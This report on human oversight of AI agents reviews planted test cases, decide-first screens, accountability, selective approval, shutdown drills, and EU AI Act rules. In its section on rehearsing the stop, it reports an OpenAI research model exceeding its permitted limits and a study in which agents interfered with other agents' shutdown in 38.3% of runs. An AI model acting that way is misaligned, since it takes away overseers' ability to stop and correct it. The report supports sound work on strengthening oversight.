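Planted cases are good for measurement because the organisation knows the right answer. But in Anthropic's study of approval prompts, each tester saw only one planted command, so the study measured the group and provides almost no information about any individual.

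Measuring one operator's catch rate takes many more cases. If an operator catches 15 of 25 planted problems, the true rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 77%. If the operator catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. Reading 100 planted logs at five minutes each takes more than eight hours, which is feasible over several months but not in a week.

The planted cases also make problems less rare. In the earlier example of 500 running processes, the operator had about 26 alerts to read, and at most one was real. Adding three planted cases would raise the share of alerts with a problem to find from about 4% to about 14%, and add 15 minutes of reading. Whether this would help is less certain. In the experiments on rare targets, bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also produced more false alarms, so an operator might stop more harmless work.

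Planting problems for reviewers to catch is a useful test only to the extent that the problems resemble real ones. Companies tend to plant problems they already know about, so a high score is weak evidence that reviewers would catch new ones. The planted item also has to be harmless if someone approves it. An organisation should switch the tests off during a real incident, when reviewers have no time for fake alerts.

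### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs make people think before they can rely on an AI's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One asked for the person's own decision before showing the AI's suggestion, another made the person wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. As a group, these designs led people to accept wrong suggestions less often than simply showing a suggestion and an explanation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may help least the reviewers who need them.

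Swaroop and colleagues found the same reduction among hurried people, but accuracy improved little and people took about a third longer. Slowing down this much makes sense for a few irreversible decisions, such as a change to a live database, but not for an operator with 67 alerts and twenty minutes.

A workable review screen for long logs might show the agent's commands first, ask the operator to record a quick judgement, and only then show the monitoring tool's verdict and reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested such a screen on operators.

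### A second reviewer and personal accountability

In Skitka's simulator, pairs of students did no better than individuals, although two reviewers should catch more problems than one. If each catches 70% of problems independently, together they will catch 91%, because both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

Two reviewers' error rates can't simply be multiplied, because the reviewers aren't independent. Both see the same advice from the same tool, and each may assume that the other is checking. A better arrangement would hide the first reviewer's answer from the second and free the second from other work, which Skitka's second students had to do. But it would double the reviewing time for each decision, and the experiment with pairs didn't test it.

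Making one person answerable has somewhat better support. In another experiment with the simulated flight task, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the kinds of errors that automation bias produces. Similarly, in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt answerable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way.

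The effect of accountability depends a good deal on what operators have to answer for. A company that tracks how quickly operators clear their queue makes them accountable for speed, even if its official policy is careful review. If managers challenge only decisions to stop experiments, operators will learn to let experiments run. Accountability is easy to introduce, but it can't give a tired operator more time, and nobody has published a test of it on people supervising AI agents.

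### Asking people less often

Selective review saves the person's attention for milestones or risky steps. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years' programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected came up. The engineers worried most about subtle bugs that pass review.

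Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to ask the developer for approval. Its software first applies fixed rules, such as never changing a particular folder. It then scores each proposed action using features such as the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Some actions go ahead silently, others go ahead and are noted in a summary, and the riskiest wait for the developer.

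Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes. They gave it the history of an invented cautious developer, and an AI judge marked four of the changes as ones this developer should see. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences written as instructions, asked about only two of the four and nothing else. For an invented easy-going developer, the judge rated no check-ins as necessary, but Hedwig still asked four times.

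The test shows when the software asks questions, but no real person answered them, so it can't show whether people catch more problems when they get fewer questions. Asking less often might keep people closer to the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands early in a session, but that was only 17%. Milestones may help more because they change what people judge. Claude Code users are much more likely to reject a plan than a single action, although a plan may not reveal the dangerous step.

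Learning from approvals can also reduce checks on developers who approve by reflex. Hedwig treats an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that the developer wants fewer check-ins, and Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. The software couldn't distinguish reflexive approval from well-founded trust, so it would ask less often in both cases. As a partial safeguard, Hedwig keeps asking about some changes, including those that affect how other programs use the code, even when the developer usually approves.

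In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every mark and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for errors where they knew the AI was weak, or making sure that borderline answers got a fair mark. The workshops recorded participants' preferences and feelings, so they don't show that the selective approaches found more errors.

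When people review only selected actions, catching problems in the rest depends on the software that sorts them. That software may be an AI reviewer. OpenAI estimates that its own AI monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored.

### Rehearsing the stop

In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring caught a research model exceeding its permitted limits, and a person acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff weren't sure whether they should have stopped it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

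A rehearsal might have exposed both problems. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. Agents get no system access until they pass. The test should cover agents working as a team, because stopping them one at a time can miss what they do together.

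In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a possible drill. A staff member gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a message to a supplier and an account update that wait in a queue. Halfway through, someone withdraws the agent's permission. Someone else, who can't accept a green dashboard light as proof, then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the agent's passwords no longer work, any tasks it passed on have ended, and the logs recorded all this.

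Some evidence supports testing agents together. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports a September 2026 study of 17 AI models in which one agent interfered with another's shutdown in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These were laboratory tests, and the rate in working systems is unknown. The same article describes an analysis of 1,213 AI incidents in which about 80% had no usable way to stop the system. Four out of five of those cases lacked legal authority rather than technology, so shutdown drills should establish who may give the order as well as test the switch.

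OpenAI responded to its September problem with a system called Control Room. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room that the job may continue before producing any output. Once someone orders a stop, the models stop producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The underlying process may keep running without that output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system.

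A stop that takes 35 seconds is a big improvement on one that may not work at all. But much of the September delay probably came from uncertainty about whether to stop, which a faster switch doesn't remove. OpenAI's rule about pausing within 30 minutes addresses that uncertainty more directly. A drill could show whether staff follow the rule, particularly if it starts with an unexpected alert at 4 a.m.

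No organisation appears to have published the results of a shutdown drill with AI agents. The nearest evidence comes from real events. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, the UK's AI Security Institute ended runs and isolated machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July. RAND, an American research organisation, has reported on four runs of a crisis game about uncontrolled AI agents, in which the players advised a president. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play about an AI system in a high-stakes situation. Discussion exercises like these can show whether people know their roles, but they don't require anyone to stop a running process.

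In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (the agencies write "SI" for super intelligence), organisations should have shutdown policies that also cover monitoring failures, and should confirm that the shutdown mechanism works before restarting agents. In September, California's governor ordered recommendations on an emergency stop for the most capable models, with independent checks that it keeps working.

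### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the protections by how strong the evidence is that they improve people's decisions, not by how much an organisation would gain from them.

| Rank | Protection | Best evidence | Tried with people supervising AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training with a tool that fails | Several controlled experiments with students, with large drops in some errors | Indirectly, in one coding study without a comparison group |
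| 2 | Deciding before seeing the advice | Several controlled experiments, with less bad advice followed but little gain in accuracy | No |
| 3 | Accountability for accuracy | One controlled experiment with students, and a pattern among pilots | No |
| 4 | Fewer and better alarms | Before-and-after studies in hospitals, which mostly counted alarms | No |
| 5 | Planted test cases | Good as a measurement, but little sign of lasting improvement | Yes, as a measurement only |
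| 6 | Selective review | Surveys of preferences and a test with invented users | No |
| 7 | Shutdown drills | No published results | No |
| 8 | A second reviewer with other work | An experiment that found no benefit | No |

The second reviewer ranks last because it failed when researchers tested it, whereas drills might work. The alarm studies are the only ones that changed professionals' daily work, and they would rank higher if researchers had measured how people responded.

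Organisations can use drills and planted cases without waiting for a trial, because both produce their own evidence. A drill, for example, shows whether the agents stop. By contrast, a company can't easily tell whether training or decision screens have improved its operators' judgement unless it also measures that judgement, and planted cases are the obvious way to do so.

### What the law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. An agent that writes software usually isn't classed as high-risk, and the Act largely excludes research and testing before a system's release, so it probably would not have covered evaluations like ExploitGym.

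Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the Act's current text before relying on either set of dates.

The article requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to design it so that the people overseeing it can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. Awareness is the weakest of these safeguards. Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes, and the untrained students in the life-support experiments had received a clear warning.

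Providers may build oversight measures into the system or list measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers otherwise largely decide how to organise the work. Neither article limits how many systems one person may watch, how long a shift may last or how many decisions a person may make per hour. Faas and colleagues describe an account of effective oversight that goes further. It requires overseers to be in control of themselves, which rules out anyone who is badly fatigued.

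The Act has a more specific rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. Skitka's findings on pairs suggest that a second person adds little when both rely on the same tool and one of them is busy, so the benefit of this rule will depend on how strictly deployers keep the two checks separate.
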